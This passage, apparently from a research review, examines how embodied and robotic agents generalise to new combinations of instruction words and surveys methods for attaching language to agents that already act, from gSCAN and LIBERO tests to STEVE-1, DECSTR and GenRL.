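| Held out of training | Instructions | What the test requires |
|---|---|---|
| A random tenth | 80 | combining three words after training on almost every pair of them |
| "Red duck" with any verb | 4 | recognising a red duck from other red things and other ducks |
| "Lift" with ducks of any colour | 10 | lifting an object the agent has only found, pushed and fetched |
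| Five colours with ten of the objects | 200 | the same as for the red duck, but with 50 pairs |
| Everything about ducks | 40 | knowing a word that the agent never learned |

Holding out a random tenth of the instructions is the easiest of these tests. An agent that never trained on "lift the red duck" has almost certainly trained on "find the red duck" or "push the red duck". The chance that all four instructions about red ducks are missing is about 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. A high score on a random test is therefore weak evidence that the agent could recognise a red duck if it had never encountered one in training.

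The test also depends on which objects are in the room. If the room contains a red duck and a blue ball, an agent told to find the red duck can succeed by understanding only "duck". To check that it uses both words, researchers need to add a duck of another colour and another red object, or add just one of them and vary which one between trials.

### Red ladders and orange ducks

In the 2017 word-learning experiments, Hermann and colleagues taught agents 40 shape words, 13 colour words and many pairs such as "green chair", then tested them on pairs left out of training, such as "red ladder". Both objects in each test room matched left-out pairs, so an agent could not succeed just by choosing the object that looked less familiar.

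The agents understood the new pairs. A second group trained only on pairs of colour and shape words, so they had to work out from "blue chair", "green chair" and "blue hat" which part of the picture went with each word. They also understood the new pairs and needed fewer training episodes, probably because a two-word instruction carries more information than a single word.

(It isn't clear how many pairs the researchers held out. A caption says about 10%, but the main text appears to exclude every pair containing any of five shapes or four colours, which would be 205 of the 520 pairs, or 39%. The caption is more plausible. Otherwise, the second group would never have received "red" or "ladder" in training at all.)

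The agents also learned "larger" and "smaller" on ten shapes, including guitars and hats, and applied them almost perfectly to new shapes. They applied "lighter" and "darker" to new colours less reliably, though still clearly better than chance.

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* reports a similar test of DeepMind's Playroom agents, with a much richer set of instructions. The researchers chose a colour and an object at random, orange and duck, and removed every episode with an orange duck in the room from the training data, even if nobody had mentioned it. This took out about 23,000 episodes but left other orange objects and ducks of other colours. The agent then had to lift an orange duck in a room that also contained other ducks, and to name the colour of an orange duck. It did almost as well as an agent trained on all the data.

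This is good evidence because the ducks were missing from both the recordings and the agent's practice in the simulator. But it covers one combination, and the researchers only expect that others would give similar results. (The experiment with fewer recordings about placing objects was not a test of this kind, because the agent still trained on some of them.)

### Verbs and the word "not"

Besides recognising new kinds of object, an agent following instructions may have to do something with an object that it has never done before. *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent* (Hill, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019) tested this in a simulated 3D room with an agent that learned from reward.

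The agent learned to find every object in a set but to lift only some of them. "Find a helicopter" meant going within two metres of it and looking at it for five steps without lifting it. "Lift a helicopter" meant holding it more than half a metre off the ground for two seconds. When told to lift the objects it had only learned to find, the agent succeeded almost every time. In a second experiment, it learned to lift every object but to put only some of them on a bed or a tray. When told to put the other objects there, it put them in the right place more than 90% of the time.

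The simulator made new combinations easier to handle than they would be for a robot. Lifting a pencil took much the same actions as lifting a helicopter, so the agent didn't have to work out a new grip.

The same agent had much more trouble with "not". In a room with a box and one other object, it could be told to find something that was not a box. It learned this for some objects, and the researchers then tested it on objects whose names it knew but had never met in a "not" instruction:

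| Objects used with "not" in training | Success on those objects | Success on other objects |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 40 | 97% | 60% |
| 100 | 91% | 78% |

Guessing would give 50%, so after training with six objects, the agent was more likely to go to the object it was supposed to avoid. The researchers suspect that it had learned "not a box" as a name for the other objects in the training set, which doesn't help with a new object. With 100 objects, it did much better, scoring 78%, but an agent that understood 56% of the instructions and guessed the rest would get the same score.

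This weakness matters when people give agents goals. If an agent like the one trained on six objects were told to tidy up but not to touch the jigsaw, it might well put the jigsaw away first.

### Why the agent's view made a difference

Hill and colleagues also wanted to know why their agent generalised better than many earlier networks. They built the putting task in two worlds, the 3D room and a nine-by-nine grid that the agent saw from above. In both, the agent practised putting three objects on the bed and was then tested with seven others that it had only lifted.

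| World | Success on practised objects | Success on the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| Grid seen from above | 99% | 40% |
| Grid with the view centred on the agent | 93% | 60% |
| 3D room in first person | 99% | 63% |

Centring the view on the agent accounted for most of the difference. When the view moves with the agent, a bed two steps ahead always appears in the same part of the picture. In the view from above, the same situation can appear almost anywhere, and the agent has to learn to act the same way in each case. Hiding part of the grid without centring the view helped less.

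The variety of objects seems to matter too. The 63% in the 3D room is well below the 90% in the earlier experiment, presumably because the researchers cut the number of objects to match the grid.

Moving around gave the agent another advantage. The team trained an almost identical network to look at one still image of two objects and answer whether the "red ball", for example, was on the left or the right. It answered correctly for about 80% of new colour and shape pairs. The agent, which could walk up to the objects, was correct every time. It saw each object from many angles and distances, which made it less likely to connect a word with one picture. The comparison isn't perfect, because the still images showed the objects from further away, and the network trained on them also did slightly worse on familiar pairs.

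Another experiment suggests that an agent can learn to handle new combinations without any words. The agent started in a grid with four objects of one kind, such as red squares, and four of another. Only one kind brought reward, and collecting the wrong kind ended the episode. Some agents received the name of the right kind. The others had to guess with their first object and, if it was right, collect the rest of that kind, so they would collect all four about half the time and none the other half.

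The researchers trained both groups of agents on half of the colour and shape combinations and tested them on the other half. To make the comparison fair, they counted only episodes in which the first object was right. The agents without language did worse at first, but the difference almost disappeared with more training. They had learned to treat colour and shape as separate properties because the task rewarded them for it. This shows that agents can learn these properties without words, but not that these agents could have connected the properties with words.

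### What a grid world isolates

In a 3D room, an agent may fail because it misunderstood the instruction, overlooked the object or dropped it. The gSCAN benchmark, introduced in *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020), removes most of these complications. It gives a network a command such as "push the small red square cautiously" and a map of a six-by-six grid. The network must output the full sequence of actions, and it gets credit only if every action matches the expected answer.

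The networks learn from more than 300,000 examples. The tests then use combinations that never appear in those examples. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, repeated them a year later with a transformer, and the results were very uneven:

| Held out of training | Ruis and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow squares named by colour and shape | 55% | 100% |
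| Red squares as the target | 24% | 99% |
| Calling a certain size of circle "small" | 35% | 99% |
| Pushing a heavy kind of square | 93% | 100% |
| Walking to a target in the south-west | 0% | 0% |
| "Cautiously", after one example | 0% | 0% |
| "Pull" together with "while spinning" | 23% | 22% |

The "small" test is hard because training commands refer to circles of that size only as "the circle" or "the large circle". The network has to learn that "small" depends on the other circles in the grid.

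Qiu and colleagues' transformer lets the words affect how the network processes the map, and vice versa. When they removed this exchange, success on red squares fell from 99% to 32%. Picking out a new kind of object was therefore largely solved by 2021, at least in this grid, without any special component for grammar.

Most of the transformer's remaining failures were in choosing what to do. In the spinning test, it reached the right object 88% of the time but did not combine pulling with spinning correctly. Spilsbury, Marttinen and Ilin (2023), in *Generating Demonstrations for In-Context Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning*, distinguish between responding to a new combination of inputs, such as a red square, and producing a new combination of outputs, such as a spin followed by a pull. Standard transformers can do the first quite well but struggle with the second.

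The south-west problem has a simple remedy. A network that plans the whole route in advance has never had to produce that sequence of turns and steps, so it typically walks far enough south or far enough west, but not both. *Recursive Decoding* (Setzler, Howland and Phillips, 2022) has the network choose one action at a time, updating the map after each. Once the network has gone far enough west, the target is due south, which is a familiar situation.

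With this change, and with agents that started facing random directions, exact matches rose from 0% to 44%. The network often took a different valid route, and when Setzler and colleagues counted these routes as correct for simple walking commands, it succeeded 86% of the time. Success on sequences longer than any in training also rose, from 2% to 84%. Embodied agents such as SIMA already keep observing their surroundings as they act, so they are less likely to have this problem.

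Looking again did not help with the adverbs. *Improving Systematic Generalization Through Modularity and Augmentation* (2022) still listed both adverb tests as unsolved. Spilsbury and colleagues later reported much better results on commands that combine "pull" with "while spinning". Their system first writes related commands it can already carry out in the same grid, such as pulling the object normally or walking to it while spinning. It then uses its own solutions to these as examples for the new command.

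Even the solved tests needed a lot of data for a language with only 18 words. Qiu and colleagues found that success on most of them dropped considerably when they trained on less than about 40% of the 360,000 examples, or about 144,000.

A network that is better at one kind of combination can be worse at another. Qiu and colleagues added commands such as "walk to the blue square north of the red circle". Their transformer was right 95% of the time with new pairs of objects. For "south west of", which did not appear in training, its accuracy was only about 50%, compared with 75% to 82% for the older networks.

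### Does pretraining fix the problem?

All the networks described so far learned their words from the task itself, whereas a vision-language-action model's pretraining data probably included "red duck" many times. Researchers can leave a combination out of the model's action training, but they can't easily keep it out of the pretraining data. The test then measures whether the model can connect a phrase it already learned in pretraining with the right movements.

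Robotics researchers have studied this more closely than researchers working on video games. Many use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, on which the best models succeed in more than 95% of attempts. But *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) argues that scores above 90% largely reflect memorised responses to the training tasks rather than an understanding of the instructions.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changes the tasks in seven ways, for example by moving the camera, dimming the lights or rewording the instruction. Language appears to be one of the strengths of one model, OpenVLA-OFT, which succeeded 79.5% of the time with changed instructions, compared with 56.4% with a changed camera and 31.9% when the robot started in a different position.

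However, this average combines groups of tasks with very different results. With changed instructions, the model succeeded 99.0% of the time in the Object group but only 53.2% in the Goal group. The Goal tasks all take place in the same scene, so the model needs the instruction to know which one to do. In the other groups it can get much further by recognising the scene, and rewording the instructions would not affect a model that ignored them completely.

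This makes it hard to interpret the higher scores of newer models. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 91.2% with changed instructions, the highest score among the models it compares. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 83.9% for another model and warns that the benchmark doesn't show that a model understands all variations in language. Rewording an instruction also differs from combining known words in a new way, since the robot may still be carrying out a task it has practised many times.

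### Succeeding without the words

Suppose a robot's training data contains a kitchen scene in which people always put the bowl on the stove, and an office scene in which they always close the drawer. The model can learn to put the bowl on the stove whenever it sees the kitchen. The instruction adds nothing, because the picture already determines the task:

```
P( action | image, instruction )  ≈  P( action | image )
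```

If the test uses the same scenes and tasks, this model can score 100% without using a single word. Now suppose the researchers try k different instructions in the same kitchen, all equally often and all requiring different actions. The best score a model can get without using the words is then:

```
k = 1     100%
k = 2      50%
k = 4      25%
```

*LangForce* tested a robot model without varying the instruction in this way, and the model did almost as well without instructions as with them. The researchers attribute this result to the close similarity between the training and test scenes.

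*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) removed the instruction from several existing models and found that they all still scored highly on LIBERO. When given new instructions in familiar scenes, the models tended to carry out the task they had practised there. They followed the same instructions better when the objects from the practised task were absent. A robot that had practised with a bowl, for example, would reach for the bowl when it saw it, even if someone had asked for the cup.

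*CAST* (2025) found that, without special training to use the words of its instructions, a robot that moves around buildings also largely ignored them and did something generally sensible. It could succeed at "move between the rows of chairs" just by not bumping into anything, but it had trouble when it had to reach a particular object.

### Using the words to recall a movement

A model can also depend heavily on the instruction while having learned the wrong meanings for its words. If the mug was always on the left during training, the model may learn to reach left whenever the instruction contains "mug".

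*Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) tested SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, on new combinations of familiar objects and table regions. During training, each object appeared in three regions. In the test, it appeared in two other regions, where the robot had previously picked up only different objects.

SmolVLA succeeded 44% of the time with the familiar pairings and 0% with the new ones. With the familiar pairings it always reached the right object, so its failures came later in the task. With the new ones it often still grasped something, which suggests that much of its grasping skill survived, but it no longer reliably used the instruction to approach the right object.

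This differs from the red ladder test because the new combination is between a word and a place, not between two words. But it is an even more basic requirement, because someone who asks for a mug expects the robot to look for it wherever it is.

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of failure. Some models follow the scene and ignore the instruction, while others use the instruction to recall a familiar movement. A test without instructions reveals only the first kind, because a model that has memorised a movement for every sentence will also fail when it receives no sentence. Researchers have to move the objects to reveal the second kind.

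### Which remedies worked

The remedy depends on the kind of failure. If the model follows the scene rather than the instruction, it needs training examples in which different instructions call for different actions in the same scene. *CAST* creates these from existing recordings by adding counterfactual labels. These are other instructions the robot could have received at a given moment, paired with actions that would fit them.

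The researchers compared a model trained with these counterfactual labels to an otherwise identical one trained only on descriptions of what the robot had actually done. When several actions were plausible, such as placing an object in a pot or on a cloth, the ordinary model often wavered between them. The model trained with counterfactual labels chose correctly and succeeded twice as often.

Another remedy is to give the words more weight when the model acts, much as guidance did in SIMA. *When Vision Overrides Language* proposes a version for robots. But *Seeing Is Not Reaching* warns that giving language more influence does not necessarily make a robot more likely to reach the object where it is now. If a model has learned that "mug" means left, giving the word more weight could strengthen the robot's tendency to reach left, even if the mug has moved.

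*Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deals with the second failure more directly. A separate component locates the object named in the instruction and guides the robot's hand to a position from which the model has previously picked things up. The model then takes over, with no further training. The largest gains in success rate were 56.8 percentage points in simulation and 75.0 on a real robot. Because these gains depend on the separate component locating the right object, they are stronger evidence that the model's movements can be reused than that the model itself has learned to generalise.

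*Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) presents a method meant to fix the model itself. The method first identifies the task from the instruction alone, before the scene can influence the interpretation. It then connects the task with what the robot sees and retrains the link to the robot's actions.

There is also evidence that some models follow reworded instructions well. *APT* (2026) taught two models to pick up objects and put them in a box, among other tasks. The researchers then changed verbs and nouns in the instructions, and asked for objects from one task in another. Both models did almost as well as before. APT's own model could also do two tasks from one long instruction, which the researchers take as a sign that it kept more of its original understanding of language. All the objects had appeared in training,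 and both models already succeeded at each task more than 80% of the time.

### What this means for the SIMA agents

The first SIMA did much better than its no-language baseline, so it wasn't just reacting to what it saw. The comparison doesn't rule out memorised movements, although these would be less useful in a large game world, where the nearest tree is rarely in the same place twice.

Tests on games left out of training do not isolate the agents' handling of new combinations of known words, because much else changes with the game and some instructions were already familiar. SIMA 2's tomato and emoji demonstrations address this more directly, but they are not controlled tests.

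A controlled test would be easiest in one of DeepMind's own environments. The researchers could remove every recording of someone putting a mug in the sink, but keep recordings of mugs on shelves and plates in the sink. They would then put the trained agent in a kitchen with a mug, a plate, a shelf and a sink, and give it each of the four instructions from the same starting point. They could also run the no-language baseline there. Repeating the test with the objects moved would show whether the agent had memorised where to go.

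### Reasons for optimism and doubt

The strongest reason for optimism is that the worst failures can be traced to the training data. Robot models ignore the words when each scene has only one task, and they memorise places when each object appears in only a few. DeepMind's Playroom varied the room in every episode, and setters could ask for almost anything in it. An agent trained on those recordings handled instructions about orange ducks even though it had no pretrained language model. Hill and colleagues' agent also generalised to new objects without components designed for grammar, and it did better when trained on more words and more varied views. If the training data explains these failures, an agent with rich experience and varied instructions should handle many new combinations, and pretraining should help it further.

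The main reason for doubt is that the successful tests mostly involved recognising an object or applying a familiar action to it. People's requests contain much more, such as the exception and the manner of acting in "Tidy the room but leave the jigsaw out, and be quiet". The closest tests used "not" and "cautiously", and agents' results on these were among their worst. Hill and colleagues' agent needed 100 examples of things to avoid before it chose correctly between two objects 78% of the time. In gSCAN, Ruis and colleagues' network still succeeded in fewer than 5% of tests after 50 examples of "cautiously".

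Modern language models handle both words very well in text, so these old results probably underestimate what an agent built on one could do. But the SmolVLA result shows that a pretrained model can stop matching a familiar word to the right action when an object moves to a different part of the table. Researchers would need to test exceptions and adverbs in the same way, with combinations held out of the action training and several instructions for each scene. Until then, it is safer to expect an agent to fetch an unfamiliar combination of colour and object than to expect it to follow an unfamiliar instruction containing "don't".

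## How can language be added to an agent that can already act?

An agent that learned to act without words may already have a goal space, as the XLand agents do. Researchers can then leave its policy unchanged and train a second model to turn each sentence into one of its goal codes. *Language-Conditioned Goal Generation* (Colas, Akakzia and colleagues, 2020) proposes this for any policy that takes its goals as codes.

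If z stands for a goal code, the chance that a sentence leads to a certain behaviour is:

```
P(behaviour | sentence)  =  Σ over z   P(z | sentence)  ×  P(behaviour | z)

translator             policy
```

The policy receives the translator's code instead of the sentence. If the translator picks a suitable code 90% of the time and the policy then achieves the goal it represents 80% of the time, the agent will follow the instruction in about 72% of cases.

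For this to work, the goal space needs a code for what the sentence means. XLand has no code for "fragile", so even a perfect translator could not convey that word to the policy. The translator must also produce codes similar to those the policy was trained on, because a policy's response to an unfamiliar code is unpredictable. Finally, the translator has to learn which codes go with which sentences. It could learn this from descriptions written by people, or from a pretrained model that already links words with images.

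Since 2020, researchers have added language to several agents that could already act. Most of these agents had learned a lot from people before anyone gave them an instruction.

### Labelling a small part of the recordings

In *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, Lynch and Sermanet (2020) used a simulated robot arm at a desk with a sliding door, a drawer, three buttons and a block. People operated the arm for about seven hours without set tasks.

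The researchers cut these recordings into about 10 million overlapping clips of one to two seconds and treated the last image of each clip as the goal. The policy learned to predict the operator's movements from the current image and this goal image, so the clips didn't need labels. For 10,000 of the clips, people also wrote an instruction that would have led to the movements, such as "press the red button and then release it".

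One network turned goal images into codes of 32 numbers, and another did the same for sentences. Both fed the same policy:

```
z = image encoder(goal image)   or   z = sentence encoder(instruction)

loss = − Σ over steps  ln P( operator's action | current image, z )
```

Training averaged this loss over the two kinds of goal. The policy could learn most of the skill of opening drawers from the unlabelled clips, so the sentence encoder only had to learn to turn "open the drawer" into a code that made the policy do it.

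The tests covered 18 tasks, one at a time or four in a row:

| Training data | Goal given as | Single tasks | Four in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations of the 18 tasks, with instructions | sentence | 20.0% | 7.1% |
| Play | image | 66.4% | 53.0% |
| Play, with 10,000 instructions | sentence | 68.6% | 52.1% |
| The same, with a pretrained sentence encoder | sentence | 74.1% | 61.8% |

In the two middle rows, the arm did about as well with sentences as with images, so most of its failures probably came from poor control and not from misunderstanding the instruction. Free play was also better training than demonstrations of the test tasks, even when the researchers cut the play down to about an hour and a half, the same length as the demonstrations.

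Language labels were less scarce than Lynch and Sermanet suggest when they emphasise that less than 1% of the data needed language, because that figure counts overlapping clips. Laid end to end, the 10,000 labelled clips of one to two seconds would last about 3 to 5.5 hours, compared with 7 hours of play.

About 74% of the test instructions had also appeared in the training data, so the researchers tried about 15,000 instructions with unfamiliar synonyms. The agent succeeded 37.6% of the time when it had learned language only from the labelled clips, and 60.2% with the pretrained sentence encoder. With instructions in 16 other languages, the rates were 27.9% and 56.0%. A rate of 27.9% is surprisingly high for an agent that had learned only English, since random movements never succeeded. The agent may sometimes have passed by doing what people usually did from the same starting position.

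Some failures had nothing to do with language. For example, the arm sometimes flipped into an awkward position that the human operators had probably avoided. A person could sometimes get it out of that position by typing a few instructions.

The agent learned from images and sentences at the same time, so this method does not quite add language late. But it shows that a policy can learn mainly from unlabelled behaviour and still follow sentences. A similar later system, from *What Matters in Language Conditioned Robotic Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data* (2022), substantially improved on earlier results in CALVIN, a benchmark for long sequences of robot tasks.

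### Turning a sentence into the code for a video clip

STEVE-1, the Minecraft agent that needed guidance to stop it ignoring instructions, learned to act before it learned to follow text. Lifshitz and colleagues started with VPT, a model that had learned to predict players' key presses and mouse movements from 70,000 hours of online gameplay video but had no reliable way to take instructions.

The researchers made the goal codes with MineCLIP, a separate model trained to match Minecraft videos with their transcripts. MineCLIP turns 16 frames of video, less than a second of play, into a list of numbers.

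They first trained the policy to pursue these codes without words, using a form of hindsight relabelling. They picked a random moment in a recording, computed the code for the frames leading up to it, and trained the policy as if this had been the player's goal all along. If the player was chopping a tree at that moment, the policy learned which actions lead to chopping a tree. The recordings contained 54 million frames, or about a month of play.

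MineCLIP can also turn a sentence into a code, but the team had trained the policy only on codes for video. They therefore trained a small network, the translator, to turn the code for "chop a tree" into the kind of code that a clip of someone chopping a tree would have. To train it, they matched 2,000 clips with instructions by hand, which took a few hours. They added 8,000 instructions written by a language model and used MineCLIP to find clips that fitted them.

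The whole process cost about $60 in computing. With a suitable instruction, STEVE-1 collected 75 times as much dirt and 4.9 times as much wood as VPT did without one. When the researchers gave the same goal training to a network that had not first learned from gameplay, it could collect dirt but could not find and chop down trees. Most of STEVE-1's skill therefore came from VPT, and the later training made it possible to direct that skill with instructions.

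The translation was imperfect. On some tasks, STEVE-1 did better when the researchers gave it the code for a video clip instead of a sentence. The policy was the same in both cases, so it must have been able to do more than the sentences got it to do. Wording also mattered a lot, even between prompts that most people would take as the same request. STEVE-1 collected an average of 9.2 blocks of dirt when told to "get dirt", but 26.7 when told to "get dirt, dig hole, dig dirt, gather a ton of dirt, collect dirt".

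STEVE-1 almost never succeeded when told directly to build a tower or make wooden planks. When the researchers first told it to gather the materials and then switched to the final task, it built a tower 50% of the time and made planks 70% of the time. Each of its goal codes describes less than a second of video, so a code can represent what building a tower looks like but not the preparation required. STEVE-1 would also have trouble with "chop the tree, but leave the flowers", because a clip containing flowers doesn't show whether the flowers matter.

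### An agent that chose its own goals

The closest case to adding language late is DECSTR, which Akakzia, Colas and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Grounding Language to Autonomously-Acquired Skills via Goal Generation*. The agent controls a simulated robot arm, and it learned to move three blocks (red, green and blue) without any recordings of people or any sentences.

DECSTR's goal codes consist of nine true-or-false statements. Three are about whether a pair of blocks is close together, and six are about whether one block is above another. There are 512 patterns of true and false, but only 35 are physically possible, including stacks of two or three blocks and pyramids. DECSTR gave itself a reward when the blocks matched its target pattern.

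It chose its goals from the patterns it had already come across. It sorted them into five groups by when it had discovered them, and practised each group according to this formula:

```
chance of practising group i   ∝   (1 − C_i) × |LP_i|

C_i    recent success rate on the group
LP_i   how much that rate has changed

40%, up from 20%:   (1 − 0.4) × 0.2 = 0.12
80%, up from 70%:   (1 − 0.8) × 0.1 = 0.02
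```

In this example, DECSTR would practise the first group six times as often as the second. A group whose success rate is falling also gets more practice, which helps the agent relearn what it has forgotten.

After DECSTR had spent an initial period on its own, the simulator began to help it by sometimes starting an episode with two or three blocks already stacked, and half the time by putting a block in the gripper. DECSTR mastered all 35 patterns with this help, although it needed more than 1.2 million episodes to reach an average success rate of 95%. It learned significantly less well when the help was removed.

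DECSTR was trained with language only after it had learned to act. As it pursued goals, a program described one change that had taken place, using one of 102 simple sentences such as "put green below red". This produced 5,000 examples, each with a starting pattern, a sentence and a final pattern. A second network, the goal generator, learned to propose final patterns that fitted a given starting pattern and sentence. Training it took a few minutes on one processor, while learning to act had taken about three days on 24.

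The goal generator did more than repeat its examples. On average, a sentence fitted 16.7 end patterns from a given start, of which the training data contained only 3.4. In every test, at least 93% of the generator's proposals fitted the sentence, and in 100 tries it found at least 90% of the patterns that did. It also coped with sentences the researchers had held out, such as "put green on top of red". (This is easier than it sounds, because the training data still contained other sentences for the same change, such as "put green above red".)

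DECSTR followed 89% of instructions on its first attempt and 99% within five. After a failure, it could use the generator to produce a different end pattern that also fitted the sentence. It could also follow instructions combined with "and", "or" and "not", because the generator can list the patterns that fit each part and set operations can combine the lists. It satisfied 74% of these combinations on the first attempt and 94% within five.

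The team compared DECSTR with an agent that learned to act directly from the sentences, without the nine statements in between. This agent succeeded 76% of the time and never learned to stack blocks, but it reportedly trained for only 14,000 episodes. Unless that number is a misprint, DECSTR had far more practice, so the comparison shows little about the value of the separate goal codes.

A more informative comparison is with a version whose goals were target coordinates for the three blocks. It learned to build all 35 arrangements in a little over half as many episodes as DECSTR. But a goal generator trained to turn sentences into coordinates found at most 6% of the arrangements that fitted a sentence, and none of its proposals for held-out sentences fitted.

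The two agents could build the same arrangements and learned language from the same sentences, but language was much easier to add to the agent whose codes already distinguished "above" from "close". Akakzia and colleagues had chosen these relations partly because infants understand them before they can speak. So although DECSTR learned to act without language, its goal codes already contained human ideas that matched the sentences it would later receive.

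### "Put the red block on the blue one"

Suppose the three blocks start out far apart, so that all nine statements are false. Someone tells DECSTR to put the red block on the blue one. The goal generator might propose this pattern, where R, G and B are the three blocks:

```
close together          above
R,G   R,B   G,B         R>G   G>R   R>B   B>R   G>B   B>G
 0     1     0           0     0     1     0     0     0
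```

In the goal arrangement, the red block is close to the blue one and above it, and the green block is away from both. The policy then moves the arm until the blocks match this pattern or time runs out.

But the sentence also fits other patterns. Akakzia and colleagues count six end patterns for "put green on top of red" from one starting arrangement. The blocks differ only in colour, so there should also be six for putting red on blue:

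| Pattern | Where the green block is |
|---|---|
| 1 | away from both |
| 2 | beside the blue block, but not close to the red one |
| 3 | close to both |
| 4 | next to the blue block, with the red one resting on both |
| 5 | under the blue block |
| 6 | on top of the red block |

A person who gives this instruction probably wants the green block left alone, and only pattern 1 does that. The researchers designed the generator to propose every pattern that fits the instruction. If DECSTR chose evenly among them, it would involve the green block five times out of six, and might even build a stack of three. The researchers consider this variety an advantage because the agent can try another pattern when an attempt fails, but it would annoy someone who wanted only the red block moved.

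The user could narrow the choice by adding that the green block should not be close to either of the others, but they would have to anticipate what DECSTR might do with that block.

The nine statements cannot express other details, so the user cannot ask DECSTR to lower the block gently, build the stack at the edge of the table or keep it there for a minute. DECSTR also could not tell two red blocks apart by size. To add any of these, the designers would have to change the goal codes and retrain the policy.

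### Describing what the agent has just done

The policies of DeepMind's Playhouse agents took English instructions directly, so the agents had no separate goal codes. In *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents*, Sumers, Marino and colleagues (2023) let such an agent act and had a pretrained model describe the result, to teach the agent new words.

The researchers first trained an agent by behavioral cloning on human recordings from the Playhouse, after removing every episode that mentioned any of ten objects, including a plane, a banana and a racket. The agent could lift a plane but had never learned the word "plane". They then put it in a room with all ten objects and gave it the instruction "lift an object" about 10,000 times.

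After each attempt, the researchers showed the final image to Flamingo, a large model of images and text, and asked what the object was. If Flamingo answered "plane", the attempt became an example of following the instruction "lift a plane". They then retrained the agent by cloning on the last five seconds of each attempt, paired with its new instruction.

They repeated the experiment with five objects in varying colours, and asked Flamingo either for the name of the object or for its colour. The table shows how often the agent lifted the right thing:

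| New words | Before | With Flamingo's labels | With perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten object names | 7.1% | 64.4% | 97.9% |
| Five object names | 19.6% | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| Five colours | 18.4% | 80.6% | 99.5% |

The same attempts could therefore teach different words, depending on what Flamingo was asked. The agent learned the words almost completely when the labels were perfect, which shows that it had enough practice and was limited by the quality of the labels.

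Flamingo had more trouble with "food" and "toy". The bananas and carrots in the Playhouse look like plastic ones, so Flamingo often called them toys. With these labels, the agent chose correctly 60.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its success rate rose to about 85% when the researchers showed Flamingo examples of what they meant by each word.

Examples did not always help the agent. With them, the share of Flamingo's labels that contained the right name for one of the ten objects rose from 54.7% to 77.2%, but the agent trained on these labels succeeded 52.9% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the agent trained on labels produced without examples.

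The kind of mistake explains this result. Without examples, Flamingo might call a racket a "ping pong paddle", which does little harm because nobody later asks the agent for a ping pong paddle. With examples, Flamingo had learned the ten expected names and gave one of them when its confidence was low. If it calls a racket a car, the agent learns to bring a racket when someone asks for a car. When the researchers discarded the least confident half of these labels, success rose to 78.6%.

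An agent can therefore learn words from a model that is often wrong, as long as the model does not use the important words when its confidence is low. It also matters that the agent did things with obvious names. It lifted something in about 97% of its attempts, because it had learned from people who lifted things. An agent that had learned only from its own experience might spend much of its time on behaviour that Flamingo could not describe.

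The agent already knew how to use an instruction, as MIA did when it learned about drums. Sumers and colleagues note that the starting agent could instead have learned from reward on other tasks, but they did not try this. Their labels also relied on a single image, which can show what the agent lifted but not how it got there.

A recent robotics method uses the same idea to learn from failure. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a robot tries to follow an instruction, and a model of images and text identifies the task the robot actually completed. If the robot was told to put a cup on a shelf but only opened the cupboard, the attempt can become a successful example of opening the cupboard. The robot learns from these examples by reinforcement learning. The robot already has a pretrained vision-language-action model, so the method improves its skills but does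 not introduce it to language.

### Using video to connect text with behaviour

All these methods need someone or something to describe the agent's behaviour in words. *GenRL* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by using a pretrained model that already connects text with video.

The agent has a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will observe after each action. The network learned to do this from the agent's images and actions, without text or rewards. It summarises each image as an internal state. To give the agent a goal, the researchers specify a short sequence of these states for it to imitate.

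They then had to get from a sentence to such a sequence. The pretrained model, InternVideo2, turns either a sentence or eight frames of video into a code, and gives similar codes to sentences and videos with similar content. The method has four steps:

1. InternVideo2 turns clips of the agent's own experience into codes. A network called the connector learns to work out the world model's states from each code.
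2. Codes for text are not in quite the same place as codes for matching videos. To close the gap, the researchers add random noise to the video codes and train another network, the aligner, to undo it. They assume that a text code is like a noisy video code, so the aligner should move it to roughly the right place.
3. When a user types "walk", InternVideo2 produces a text code. The aligner and the connector turn it into a sequence of states that should look like walking.
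4. The agent practises inside its world model, where it earns more reward the more closely its states match the target.

The method does not require descriptions of anything the agent did. The researchers tested it on four simulated bodies, including a two-legged walker and a stick figure, and on a robot arm in a kitchen. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the level of an expert agent, the method averaged 0.80 over 14 tasks, compared with 0.70 for the next best method.

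The results varied widely. The walker stood and walked as well as the expert, but the stick figure scored only 0.35 at running and the robot arm 0.46 at switching on a light. The target sequences often showed slight movement even when the task was to keep still, which may explain some of the weaker scores in the kitchen.

GenRL is also not fully independent of human guidance. Part of its training data came from agents that explored freely, but the rest came from agents learning particular tasks from reward. This data certainly covered all 14 tasks, so the sentence mainly served to retrieve behaviour already in the data. In an experiment with the walker, training on the exploration data alone worked better than training on data from any single task, and combining all the data worked best. This result is encouraging for agents that learn from their own varied experience.

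A user can also check how GenRL has interpreted a sentence, because the world model can turn the target states back into images. If "sit down" produces pictures of a figure lying on its back, the user can reword the instruction before the agent starts practising.

GenRL has to train a new policy for each instruction, often for about 30 minutes, so nobody could use it to correct the agent while it works. *RLZero* (2024) removes this step. It starts with a behavioural foundation model, an agent that has learned a range of policies in advance, each with its own code. The method maps a description in words directly to one of these codes, and the agent can act without further training. *RLZero* reports better behaviour than earlier methods that trained the agent after receiving the instruction.

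### What each agent had before language

None of these agents combined broad abilities, goal codes of its own and no human influence:

| Agent | How it learned to act | Source of its goal codes | What linked them to words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm (Lynch and Sermanet) | people operating the arm | images and sentences, learned together | 10,000 instructions written by people |
| STEVE-1 (Lifshitz and colleagues) | videos of people playing | MineCLIP, trained on video and transcripts | 2,000 clips labelled by hand, plus generated instructions |
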